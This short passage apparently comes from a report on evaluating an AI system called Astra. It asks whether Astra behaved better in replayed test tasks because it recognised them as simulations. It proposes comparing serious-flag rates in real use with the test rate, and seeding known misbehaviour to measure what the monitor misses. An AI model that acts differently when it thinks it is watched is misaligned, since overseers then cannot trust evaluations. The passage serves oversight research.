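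The most direct check is to compare the rate of serious flags in real use after release with the 0.063 per cent from the replayed tasks. OpenAI can do this because it now monitors Astra's work for employees and much of its work for customers. A much higher rate on similar work would suggest that Astra had behaved better in the replayed tasks because it recognised the simulation. A similar rate would be good evidence against this, at least for misbehaviour the monitor can detect. To estimate how much the monitor misses, OpenAI could insert known examples of misbehaviour into the records the monitor reads and count how many it catches.
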